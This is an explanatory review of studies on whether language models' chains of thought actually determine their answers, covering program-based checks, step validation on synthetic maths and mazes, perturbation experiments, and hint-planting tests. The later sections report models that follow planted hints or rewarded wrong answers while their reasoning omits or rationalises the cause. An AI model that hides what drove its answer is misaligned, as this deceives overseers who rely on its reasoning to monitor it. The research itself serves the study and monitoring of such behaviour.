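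Model judges that read the text were poor at finding the steps that change the outcome. The best judge without training scored about one-ninth of the achievable maximum on the main test set. Training helped a lot when the final answer was wrong, raising scores to roughly half the maximum, but trained judges reached only 10–20% of the maximum when the answer was right. Wrong answers may be easier partly because the step that changes the outcome is often the one that states the answer.

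A step with a low advantage can still be necessary to a follower. Du and colleagues give the example of a logic problem that a model would solve correctly from any point in its chain. Working out one part of the expression doesn't change the model's odds of success, so the step's advantage is zero, but a follower can't reach the answer without it. The judges' poor scores show that they can't tell from the text where the model's answer could still change, but they may be able to follow the steps.

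## What is found when a program checks or runs the steps?

People and language models may repair a mistake in a chain of thought or miss it. A computer program avoids this if the steps are in a form it can process. It can run the steps, which means executing them to get an answer, or check them, which means testing whether each step is valid. If a chain copies a number wrongly from the question and then calculates correctly, it will run and may well reach the model's final answer, but it will fail the check at its first line.

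### Running a program that the model wrote

One way to guarantee that the steps determine the answer is to have software compute the answer from them. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) had a model translate each question into a program with English comments. A solver, meaning ordinary software such as a Python interpreter, then ran the program to produce the final answer. They were responding to cases where a model's answer doesn't follow from its chain of thought. In one example, a model works out how many lego sets a boy has left after selling some. Its chain of thought ends with a total of $200, but it answers 0, which none of its steps had concluded.

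For a question about 3 cars in a car park and 2 more that arrive, the program without its comments is:

```
n_cars_begin = 3
n_cars_arrive = 2
n_cars_total = n_cars_begin + n_cars_arrive
```

Python returns 5. If the model had written 4 in the second line, Python would have returned 7, and the model could not have silently corrected the mistake. Anyone who runs the program gets the same answer, so the answer cannot diverge from the written steps.

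The guarantee covers only the step from program to answer. Suppose the prompt hinted that the answer is 7, and the model wrote 4 in the second line to get there. The program would still produce 7, but it wouldn't reveal the hint. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation stage, in which the model writes the program, remains opaque. The guarantee doesn't cover the comments either, because the solver ignores them. A comment could mention 2 cars even if the next line sets the number to 4.

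*Logic-LM* (2023) presents a similar system for logic problems and describes its reasoning as faithful as long as the model has formulated the problem correctly. A right answer does require a correct formulation, but the program determines the answer either way, because the solver exactly follows whatever formulation it is given.

Lyu and colleagues also had the model, OpenAI's Codex, state the answer itself after writing the program. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell by 50.8 percentage points, from 72.3% to about 21.5%. If its programs were as good as before, then on at least half of the problems Codex wrote a program that leads to the right answer but gave a different answer. This happened so often because the programs list operations without their results, so Codex had to do all the arithmetic at once. On robot-planning tasks, where the answer largely repeats the steps, accuracy rose slightly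 without the solver.

Running a program doesn't show that its contents are true. The researchers asked people to assess programs that had produced right answers. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the raters judged only 66.7% of these programs completely correct. One program produced the correct answer that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but relied on the claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India.

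### Comparing a simulated run with a real one

Many questions don't translate well into strict code, such as "Do all parts of the aloe vera plant taste good?", an example from *FLARE* (Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues, 2024). In *FLARE*, a model writes a plan and then code in Prolog, a programming language that answers queries by searching through facts and rules. The model then writes out a simulated Prolog search and gives its answer. The code doesn't have to work, because no solver runs it.

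To measure faithfulness, the researchers then ran the code in Prolog and compared the real search with the simulated one. They used ROUGE-Lsum, a text-overlap score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. A score of 1 means the simulation matched the real execution. Models with higher scores also tended to answer more accurately.

The comparison was possible only for the code that ran, on average 67% of it. That code gave the right answer in only 47% of cases, so a model that simulated it perfectly would often have been wrong. Arakelyan and colleagues conclude that a model should stay close to its code but keep some freedom to use common sense. That freedom may improve accuracy, but it removes the guarantee that a solver provides.

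The score also doesn't measure whether the steps lead to the answer. A simulated search could match the real one in every line except the last and score highly, yet end in a different result. The model writes its final answer after the search, with the question still in its context, so it might not use the simulation even if the simulation is accurate.

### Checking every step of a word problem

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) carried out the most thorough step-by-step check so far in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, using iGSM, a benchmark of computer-generated problems that resemble school mathematics. The software that generates each problem also records which quantities a correct solution needs and how they depend on one another, so a program can check every line a model writes.

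All arithmetic is modulo 23, so numbers start again from 0 after 22. For example, 21 + 18 is 39, and subtracting 23 leaves 16.

One problem states four facts:

- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine).
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- The number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than the number of ilea in each manatee.

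The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. The reference solution takes five steps:

1. Ilea per manatee: w = 18.
2. Manatees per salt marsh: A = 3 + w = 21.
3. Salivary glands per manatee: Q = A = 21.
4. Organs per manatee: m = Q + w = 21 + 18 = 16.
5. Organs per salt marsh: z = A × m = 21 × 16 = 14.

The dependency graph has an arrow from one quantity to another if the second depends on the first, so arrows run from Q and w to m. The walruses are a distraction, because no path leads from them to the quantity in the question.

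The checker tests whether every symbol has an earlier definition, each step uses exactly the inputs in the dependency graph, the arithmetic is right, and the chain ends with the quantity in the question. Writing 21 × 16 = 15 would fail the arithmetic test. Writing m = A + w in step 4 would fail the dependency test, even though A and Q are both 21, because a manatee's organs include its glands but not the other manatees in the marsh.

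The researchers trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch, only on problems that need up to 15 operations, each with a valid chain containing no unnecessary steps. They then tested the models on 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty, including levels beyond the training range.

| Operations needed | Right answers | Right answers with an invalid chain | Invalid chains that pass the syntactic and arithmetic checks |
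|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 78.1% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 51.2% |

The last column covers only right answers with an invalid chain. The errors in these chains appear only when someone compares the chains with the problem. Training for twice as long barely changed the pattern.

It would be easy to read the 31.6% as a rate of silent correction. Most of the errors that Puduppully and colleagues could trace were of another kind. At 23 operations, 377 of the 750 invalid chains used a wrong input in some step:

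- In 234, the wrong input had the same value as the right one or gave the same result.
- In 119, a later multiplication by zero removed the error.
- In 20, the wrong value reached the answer but the answer still came out right.
- In 4, the model never used the wrong value again.

In one chain, the model had to add 7 to the number of an owl's organs but added it to the number of its cells. Both numbers were 0, so the sum was the same. In cases like these, anyone who followed the written steps would get the model's answer, and the comparison would record an agreement. Nearly all the other invalid chains contained text that the checker could not parse, often a symbol that the model had never defined.

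A mistake is also more likely to lead to the right answer here than in ordinary arithmetic, such as a problem about prices or distances. There are only 23 possible values, and about 15% of the problems have the answer 0, because any product that includes a zero is 0.

The checker can also accept a wrong chain, because it tests which quantities a step uses but not how the step combines them. If step 4 of the manatee solution were m = Q × w, it would use the right quantities, and its arithmetic, 21 × 18 = 10, would be correct modulo 23. The chain would pass but give 3 instead of 14.

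In a real case from the paper, an anteater area has 2 geckos with 6 bones each, 7 crocodiles with 0 bones and 1 lizard with 8 bones, which makes 20. The model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the lizard's bones and the number of lizards by the crocodiles' bones, and got 22. The checker marked this chain valid. On problems with 15 operations, all 20 wrong answers with chains marked valid had this type of error, as did 124 of the 132 on problems with 20 operations. The checker could also have missed some invalid chains that led to right answers, so the reported shares of invalid chains may be slightly too low.

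### Training on the wrong steps

Puduppully and colleagues then trained models on damaged chains to test how much the chains' content matters. In the "swapped" version, each problem came with its correct answer but a chain from an unrelated problem. The resulting model never wrote a valid chain, but it correctly answered 82% of the problems within the training range. When asked about the bones of a shark, it calculated the ingredients of canned peas and canned broth and reached 0, but still gave the correct answer, 11.

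The 82% is less surprising given that a model trained to answer without any chain got 87.6%. Most problems in that test are short enough to solve without written steps, and the irrelevant text didn't help. The content of the chain matters a great deal on harder problems. On problems with 15 operations, the swapped model got only 20% right, compared with 25% for the model without a chain and 99% for the model with proper chains. Beyond the training range, the swapped model's accuracy was close to the 15% that a model would get by always answering 0.

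In another version, the researchers scrambled the words and symbols at the start of each chain and left the rest intact. Scrambling the first 10% of sentences, rounded up to whole sentences, affected about 21% of the text. Accuracy was nearly the same as with clean chains, even on the hardest problems (60% against 58%). None of the scrambled chains could pass the checker, because a scrambled block doesn't parse, but most of each chain was still readable.

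The scrambled part can also contain useful results. In one example with 30% of sentences scrambled, the model took two correct numbers from the scrambled text and used them in the readable steps that followed. With 30% scrambled, the model got 75% of the 15-operation problems right, three times as many as with no chain. This is good evidence that the answers depend on text that a reader can't follow. With 75% or more scrambled, accuracy on those problems was below 5%, worse than with no chain.

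The models also pick up the style of their training chains. Ye and colleagues, who created iGSM, took the absence of unnecessary steps as a sign that models plan which quantities they need. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on chains that calculate everything in the problem, only 40% of its chains at 15 operations had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% under normal training. When they changed only which quantity a problem asked for, the normally trained model sometimes calculated quantities that only the original question needed. Such steps are valid and don't affect the answer reached by following the chain, but they weaken the case that a chain without unnecessary steps reflects planning.

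The researchers note that a model may have done useful reasoning internally even when its written chain is invalid. Their experiments do not measure whether a chain faithfully records how the model reached its answer. They also don't dispute that reading chains of thought can help people monitor models.

### Replaying a search through a maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) had earlier found a similar gap between steps and answers in mazes. They trained models with about 380 million parameters to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid. Each model first wrote a log of a search using A*, a standard pathfinding algorithm, and then gave its path.

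A* repeatedly picks the square n with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the distance travelled from the start and h(n) an estimate of the distance left to the goal. The log records each square that the search adds to its list of candidates and each square that it finishes with. A program replays the log and stops at the first illegal move, such as entering a wall. If the log reaches the goal, the program works out the path that it leads to and compares this with the path the model gave. This last comparison is the test of following the written steps, with a program as the follower.

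Across five types of maze, about half of the logs could be replayed far enough to make that comparison. In the two models trained on correct logs, 8.2% and 6.7% of all responses failed it, which is about 16% and 14% of the logs that could be compared. Some of these divergences may be copying slips, since the test sets include types of maze that the models had never seen and a path can differ by a single square.

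As in iGSM, validity declined outside the training range. In a separate experiment, 87.9% of correct paths had a valid log when the mazes were as hard as those in training, compared with 51.8% on the hardest mazes. The standard is strict, because one bad line makes a log of several thousand tokens invalid.

Training on swapped logs worked much better for mazes than for iGSM. On mazes of the type used in training, a model trained only on paths solved 10%, one trained with correct logs solved 79.9%, and one trained with logs from unrelated mazes solved 83.3%. In one test on open, cave-like mazes, a model trained on swapped logs solved 95.4%, while its counterpart trained on correct logs solved 62.1%. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar mazes differ in structure but fit the same grid, whereas harder iGSM problems need more calculations in sequence. If so, irrelevant text can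 help a model only when the model doesn't need to write down intermediate results.

Valmeekam and colleagues also trained the models further with reinforcement learning. One model's accuracy on its own type of maze rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the other model, validity stayed at around 97–98% as accuracy improved. The models with swapped logs also improved, though they never wrote a valid log. A model's answers can therefore improve without its steps becoming more valid. But in the first model, the divergence rate among comparable logs fell from about 14% to 10%, so its steps became less valid without contradicting its answers more often.

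### From small models to ordinary language

Valmeekam and colleagues ran the closest test of whether these findings carry over, in a further maze experiment. They took Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on large amounts of ordinary text, and trained it further on logs written as English sentences. The table shows how many mazes it solved.

| Further training | Same type of maze | Long corridors | Open caves |
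|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct logs and paths | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Swapped logs and paths | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

They conclude that their findings can generalise to pretrained models, because the model improved greatly with swapped logs even though none was valid. It had solved only 1.3% of the familiar mazes before this training. But it improved just as much when trained on paths alone, so the swapped logs added nothing, and correct logs were clearly better in the mazes with long corridors. The decline in validity does generalise to the pretrained model. After training on correct logs, every correct path in the first two types of maze had a valid log, but only 33.7% of correct paths in the caves had one.

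Puduppully and colleagues say that extrapolating directly to the most capable models is unwarranted, but they think failures in such a clean setting are hard to dismiss. The failures do seem to be good evidence that the problem exists, though weaker evidence of its size. The 31.6% depends on a small number range with many zeros, a strict checker and a model that got 42% of the hardest problems wrong. A large model has also learned what words mean in many contexts, and developers don't normally train it on chains from unrelated problems. The more general finding, that a right answer is weaker evidence about the steps when the problem is unfamiliar, has better support because it appears in both mathematics and mazes. It's harder to apply to a large model, since outsiders rarely know which problems its training covered.

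Ordinary language also has no fixed grammar, so the steps have to be translated before a program can check them. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn each calculation into an expression that a program can run. The translation keeps the result that the original model wrote, so the program can report that a step gives 42 where the text has 35. A language model reviews the steps that don't fit this form.

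The translator can hide errors in the reasoning. Zhong and colleagues warn that it may leave out a condition in the question so that the reasoning looks valid. They therefore have a model extract the facts and conditions from the question before showing it the chain of thought. This keeps the chain of thought from influencing the extraction, but the translator could still correct an error in the steps, such as by turning 3 × 4 = 14 into 3 × 4 = 12, as a capable follower might.

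*LogicTrack* (2026) translates each step into formal logic while the model is still reasoning. A solver then tests whether the premises Φ imply the conclusion q by checking whether

Φ ∪ {¬q}

is contradictory, that is, whether the premises could be true and the conclusion false. People leave a lot unsaid, so the system also adds background knowledge such as "a father is a parent". Without such additions, many sensible steps would fail. With too many, a bad step could pass because the translator supplied the missing argument.

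When reasoning can't be checked mechanically, *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) accepts judging it against a written list of criteria, but recommends treating the result as weaker evidence.

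## Does changing the steps change the answer?

If a model writes 12, 18 and 13 for the pens problem and answers 13, a follower will also get 13, but the model might have given the same answer without writing anything. Following, checking or running the steps can't rule this out. The experimenter has to change the text and see whether the answer changes too.

### Four ways to change a chain

Lanham and colleagues did this at Anthropic in 2023. Their main model had 175 billion parameters and answered multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks. It wrote 100 chains of thought for each question, most of them three to six sentences long, and the researchers then asked for its answer in a separate turn. They changed the chains in four ways:

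- They cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for the answer. If further sentences no longer change the answer, the rest of the chain is probably post-hoc.
- They had a second model rewrite one sentence so that it contained a mistake, and the original model continued from there.
- They had a model that couldn't see the question reword the start of the chain, and the original model again continued. This tests whether the wording carries hidden information.
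- They replaced the chain with rows of dots, to test whether extra processing alone improves the answers.

In one question, 30% of Huhulians own at least one TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The original chain multiplies the two figures and gets 7.2%, which is option D. When a mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose C, 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues give this as an example of a model choosing the closest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%. If the model had chosen 7.2%, its answer would have stayed at D, and the test would have missed the effect of the mistake.

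Rewording the chains left accuracy almost unchanged, and dots never raised it, so neither hidden wording nor extra processing explains why chains of thought helped this model. The results of cutting the chains and adding mistakes varied much more. To summarise them, the researchers plotted how often the answer matched the original against how much of the chain was intact, and measured the area above the curve. An area of 0 means the change never affected the answer.

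| Benchmark | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Effect of cutting | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
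| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The chain affected answers most on the two benchmarks where the model did worst without it. But answers can depend on the chain even when it doesn't make them much more accurate. On LogiQA, the answers changed often but accuracy hardly rose, so the chain must have changed almost as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

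Adding mistakes had a larger effect than cutting on every benchmark, but some of the difference may be chance. After each added mistake, the model wrote a new ending with some randomness in its choice of words, and a new ending can lead to a different answer even without an added mistake.

### Model size and a replication

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a measure that took less computation: how often a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. On seven of the eight benchmarks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. When models added up lists of numbers, larger models also gave the same answer either way more often, and answers changed less often on easier sums. The researchers suggested that people who need faithful explanations might have to choose a less capable model.

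Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size comparison with three families of open models. They suspected that the measure misjudges weak models. A model that can't do a task may simply favor one letter, and then it gives the same answer with and without a chain for reasons unrelated to its reasoning. They therefore divided the original score by a correction:

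normalised score = S / N,

where S is how often the model gives the same answer with and without a chain, and N is how often it picks the same letter after someone shuffles the options, both times without a chain. Higher scores are meant to indicate less faithful reasoning.

Accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the normalised score (R² = 0.74), compared with 2.5% for the original score. Bentham and colleagues argue that this casts doubt on the measure, because a score that mostly reflects whether a model can do a task gives little information about whether its reasoning is faithful. Large models may also have absorbed the knowledge that a chain of thought would otherwise supply.

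Some of the correlation comes from the arithmetic. On questions with four options, a model that always picks A has S = 1 and N = 1, so it scores 1. A model that always answers correctly also has S = 1, but after a random shuffle the right option keeps its letter only a quarter of the time, so N = 0.25 and the model scores 4. The correction therefore makes the model that is always right look four times as unfaithful as the one that always picks A. Since N can't exceed 1, the correction never lowers a score, so it makes weak models look more faithful only in comparison with strong ones.

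The original trend partly held. Both before and after the correction, larger Llama 2 models more often gave the same answer with and without a chain. But the turning point was at about 1 billion parameters in the Pythia family and apparently below 7 billion in Llama 2, rather than at 13 billion.

The objection applies more to the word "unfaithful" than to the experiment. It makes sense that a model relies less on written steps when it can solve the problems without them, and its account of a solution may still be accurate. Getting the same answer twice also doesn't show that the chain had no effect. In the pens problem, a model might use the 18 it has written even though it could have solved the problem without it. Testing this requires changing the 18 and checking whether the answer changes.

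### Altering one step and making the model go on

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered a single step a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers. They cut the text off right after that step and made the model continue. They prefer this to asking for the answer in a new turn, where the model could start again from the question. But the model can still see the question as it continues, and in one of their examples it writes that the number in the problem is 3, not 7.

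Their main model was Gemma-2-9B, which they tested on GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They sorted 21,238 continuations into three groups.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before any change | Right answer, error not mentioned | Right answer, error pointed out | Error spread to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
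| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu conclude that chains of thought are "decorative" on easy tasks and "load-bearing" on hard ones. But the three rows differ in the type of error as well as in difficulty. On GSM8K the researchers changed numbers and operators, while on the other two tasks they added misleading statements in words, such as a confident claim that a wrong option is correct. So they also ran the missing combinations of task and error type. The table shows how often the error spread.

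| Type of change | GSM8K (easy) | Multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard (hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading statement in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Errors of both types spread more often on the harder task. In a regression on all the continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of change for 0.8%. The 0.8% figure understates the effect of the type of change, which made a difference of 46 percentage points on hard arithmetic. On two other tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, about logical expressions and counting objects, changed numbers spread slightly less often than misleading statements. Changed numbers probably spread most when the task consists of calculating with them.

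The best evidence for the effect of difficulty comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, where the format and the types of change stay the same. Across 29 subjects, the share of errors that spread ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts, and it tended to be higher in subjects where Gemma was less accurate. Difficulty here is relative to the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, which was less accurate than Gemma on all three benchmarks, 12.4% of errors spread on GSM8K and 62.8% on MMLU.

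Far fewer errors spread in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled reasoning model: 5.1% on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu attribute this to checking behavior the model learned in training. But they altered steps that came after the model's thinking text, when it may already have worked out the answer.

Another language model did most of the sorting, and its labels depended heavily on how its instructions were worded. Across four wordings tried on the cases where the error hadn't spread, the share labelled as right answers that don't mention the error ranged from 4% to 89%. Two human annotators almost always agreed with each other but matched the original three-way labels only 76% of the time. Most of the mismatches were cases the model had wrongly labelled as open corrections, so the figures for open correction in the first table are probably too high.

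The share of errors that spread is more reliable, because it depends mainly on whether the final answer is wrong. But the 40.9% for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high as well, because some of its answers are words or option letters, and the scoring missed some correct ones. On a random sample, the share was 24% under the human labels and 44% under the original labels. The human-labeled share is still higher than for MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%), but the gap between the two harder benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU, is much smaller.

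### The last stated answer

Several of Jia and Mu's misleading statements include a wrong answer, so a model that gives that answer may have followed an argument or just copied the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows that such copying can distort experiments that corrupt a chain of thought.

Worked solutions in GSM8K usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B, a small model, complete solutions in which he had corrupted the first, middle or last third by swapping operators and raising numbers by one. Its accuracy was 97% with intact solutions, 98% with a corrupted beginning and 97% with a corrupted middle, but only 21% with a corrupted end. Corrupting the end also changed the number in the answer line, so this drop alone doesn't show that the last reasoning steps matter most. When Garcia removed that line but kept the reasoning, corrupting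 the end lowered accuracy by only 4 percentage points, from 96% to 92%.

He then varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. The table shows how often the same model gave the right answer.

| Reasoning | Right answer in the last line | Wrong answer in the last line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted | 95% | 2% |

Bad reasoning hardly affected accuracy when the last line gave the right answer. Garcia concludes that the answer line matters far more than the reasoning, which is true overall. But the steps still affected the model's answers, since correct reasoning raised accuracy from 2% to 40% when the last line was wrong.

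Two controls indicate that the line has to contain an answer and come at the end of the solution to have this effect. In one, Garcia moved the wrong answer from the end of the solution to a header above the question. A 7-billion-parameter model gave the wrong answer 59% of the time when it came at the end, but only 2% of the time when it was in the header. In the other, he replaced the wrong answer line with a sentence that contained no answer, and the 3-billion-parameter model never gave the wrong answer.

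The effect also shrinks in larger models. In the same experiment, Qwen 2.5 models followed the wrong last line in 59% of cases at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. The decline varies by model family, since Phi-4, which also has 14 billion parameters, followed the wrong line in 30% of cases. Garcia didn't test the largest commercial models.

Models might treat their own solutions differently from ones someone else wrote. To check, Garcia had Qwen 2.5-3B solve 300 problems, kept the 147 correct solutions, and gave them back to the model with the last line changed to a wrong one. The model followed that line 69% of the time, compared with 63% for the ready-made solutions, a difference that could be due to chance.

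The same model did need its steps while it was writing them. It got 1.5% of the problems right when Garcia stopped it before the first step, 2% after one step, 27% after three and 56% with the complete chain. These results count against the claim that chains are decorative on GSM8K. Gemma, the model in Jia and Mu's study, is larger and may need the steps less. But a model that ignores an altered step and carries on correctly still has written reasoning to use, because it writes a better step and can then rely on that one.

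Garcia presents his first experiment as a replication of work by Lanham and colleagues, and warns that earlier findings about which steps matter may reflect the position of the answer. The warning applies less directly to the test in which Lanham and colleagues added mistakes. There, the model wrote the rest of the chain after the mistake, including the conclusion, so a changed answer means the mistake affected what the model wrote next. In Garcia's experiment, the corrupted text is already complete and the model only has to read it.

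### What this means for deleting the answer

These results support the rule that a follower shouldn't see the answer line. Garcia's placement control suggests that a leftover answer is most likely to skew the test when it appears in the final line, at least with small followers.

Deleting the answer line can cause problems. Garcia first replaced it with a sentence about verifying the computation, and Qwen 2.5-7B then put a minus sign in front of 94 of its 100 answers. With a more neutral sentence, its accuracy was still 27%, compared with 61% when the answer line was there. Most of those solutions were enough to determine the answer, since Qwen 2.5-32B correctly solved all 100 of the problems it was given in that format. A researcher who used the smaller model as a follower could easily conclude that sound chains don't determine their answers. The sound chains used to measure a follower's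 false alarms should therefore have no answer line either.

### Altered thinking text in reasoning models

Two studies apply these methods to models that write separate thinking text before they reply. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, had OpenAI's o3 write plausible but flawed reasoning for 7,186 problems, from mathematics and code to law and paper reviews. They placed it at the start of the thinking text of 12 open reasoning models, which then continued. They counted a model as faithful on a problem if it met two conditions:

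- Its reasoning, explanation and answer agreed with each other, or it explained why it had changed its mind, both with and without the flawed text.
- The flawed text changed the conclusion of its reasoning or its final answer.

By this standard, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. The second condition is questionable, because a model fails it by spotting the flaw, saying so and returning to its original conclusion, which is a good use of reasoning. Most failures, however, came from the first condition, when a model contradicted itself after the flawed text, including by silently correcting it as in the Janet problem. Average scores were lowest on code (24%) and mathematics (28%) and highest on legal questions (70%).

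Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, left most of the thinking text alone and changed its conclusion. In one version, they added a sentence stating that a different option was correct. They either let the model explain before answering or made it answer immediately. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a distilled 7-billion-parameter model followed the added conclusion 23% of the time when it could explain first and 77% of the time when it had to answer immediately.

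The explanation gives the model another chance to solve the problem, as in the Janet replies that started again from 3 + 4. A wrong last line seems to influence the answer most when the model doesn't get that chance. QwQ-32B, a larger model trained with reinforcement learning, didn't fit this pattern. It followed the added conclusion in only 17% of cases with an explanation and 12% without one. These low rates are hard to count as a failure, since the added sentence gave no reason to change the answer.

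### Removing steps without adding errors

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* estimates hidden reliance without planting errors. The researchers have a language model identify which earlier steps each step needs. They then compare the model's predictions given all the earlier steps with its predictions given only the needed ones. In the pens problem, the answer 13 needs only the line 18 − 5 = 13, so hiding the other lines shouldn't change the prediction. The unfaithfulness score is the share of the model's total reliance on earlier text that goes beyond the needed steps.

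To test the score, the researchers told Qwen3-30B that an expert considered its earlier answer correct, and instructed it not to mention this. The score for the final answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on a set of mathematics problems. Across all the models and datasets, the score for the final answer correlated with uncertainty about that answer (0.33 to 0.80), but not consistently with whether the answer was right.

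The link with uncertainty may be partly mechanical, because hiding a line can hardly change a model's prediction if the model is almost certain of its answer. The score also depends on the map of supporting steps. If a step is wrongly missing from the map, the model's use of that step will look like hidden reliance.

### From edited text to ordinary reasoning

If a planted error changes the answer, the model can use that part of the text, but this doesn't show how it reached its original answer. An answer can survive an error because the model never used the step, or because it uses good steps and corrects bad ones. In the pens problem, for example, a model might use the 12 from its first line but recalculate if that number is changed to 14. An answer can also change because the model accepts a confident claim that it would never have written itself.

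Planted errors also differ from a model's own errors, and the distilled R1 models recovered far less often from their own. Jia and Mu altered only chains that had led to right answers, so their rates don't cover problems that a model gets wrong unaided. The rates apply more directly when text comes from elsewhere. Jia and Mu's examples are an AI agent reading a retrieved document or another agent's notes partway through its reasoning.

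Following the steps can make these experiments more informative, because it predicts what the new answer should be. Lanham and colleagues counted any change in the answer as a sign that it depended on the steps. Suppose an experimenter changes the 12 in the pens problem to 14 and carries the error through, so that a follower reaches 15. If the model's answer changes from 13 to 15, it has probably used the altered steps. If the answer changes to 11, the edit has affected the model, but not in the way the steps imply.

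In part of their study, Xiong and colleagues tested for the predicted change by adding a step that relabelled the answer options, so that A became B and so on. A model passed if it openly rejected the new labels and kept its conclusion, or if it accepted them and changed its conclusion to match. On GPQA, the six models passed in 29–46% of cases when the relabelling looked like an ordinary step, and in 40–69% when it looked like a revision of earlier reasoning.

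## Can reasoning lead to its answer and still hide what caused it?

Suppose a medical exam question asks a model whether red meat, dietary fat, fish or obesity increases cancer risk. Without a hint, the model would choose obesity, but the prompt contains a hint that the answer is fish. The model writes that some fish contain industrial pollutants, which build up in the body and can cause cancer after long exposure. It then answers "fish" without mentioning the hint. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) uses a similar question to illustrate how a model can build a case for a hinted answer.

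A follower who carries out these steps also reaches "fish", so there is no divergence, as with the false line in the triangle problem. Altering the steps might not expose the hint either, because the answer may really depend on the argument about pollutants. The hint had its effect earlier, by influencing which argument the model wrote, so an experimenter has to change the prompt to detect it.

### Planting a hint

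Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran the founding experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked multiple-choice examples in which the correct option always had the same letter, followed by a new question. The models often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and their chains of thought contained arguments for it but no mention of the pattern. Barez and colleagues recount that biasing the models towards wrong answers lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

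Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the test to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They asked MMLU and GPQA questions with and without a hint, and examined the cases where the model switched to the hinted option. The hints included someone's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, a black square beside one option, fake metadata, leaked grading code, and a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%. For the more troubling hints, such as unauthorised access, Claude mentioned the hint in 41% of cases and R1 in 19%.

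A model sometimes changes its answer by chance, and then it has no influence to report. The researchers therefore corrected the raw score F, the share of switches to the hinted option in which the chain of thought credits the hint:

normalised score = min( F / α, 1 ), where α = 1 − q / ((n − 2)·p).

Here n is the number of options, p is how often the model switches to the hinted option, and q is how often it switches to some other option. Suppose a model with four options switches to the hinted one on 30% of questions and to the other two on a combined 10%. If chance switches are spread evenly, the model would switch to the hinted option by chance on about 5% of questions, so α is 25/30. Dividing a raw score of 25% by α gives 30%.

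The chains of thought that omitted the hints were longer on average than those that mentioned them, so the models weren't leaving the hints out to save space. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do so on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the test scenarios their reasoning disclosed this less than 2% of the time. Rewarding Claude for correct answers to hard mathematics and coding problems made it mention hints more often, but the rate stopped rising at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA. The researchers acknowledge that hints in multiple-choice tests are contrived, and that their questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought.

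A system can also get a perfect score on this kind of test without writing better explanations. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes a wrapper that removes any hint the explanation doesn't credit and asks the model again. An uncredited hint can then no longer change the answer, so any answer that still follows a hint comes with an explanation that credits it. The paper's proof assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input, and that a helper model correctly recognises when an explanation credits a hint.

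### Newer models still follow hints

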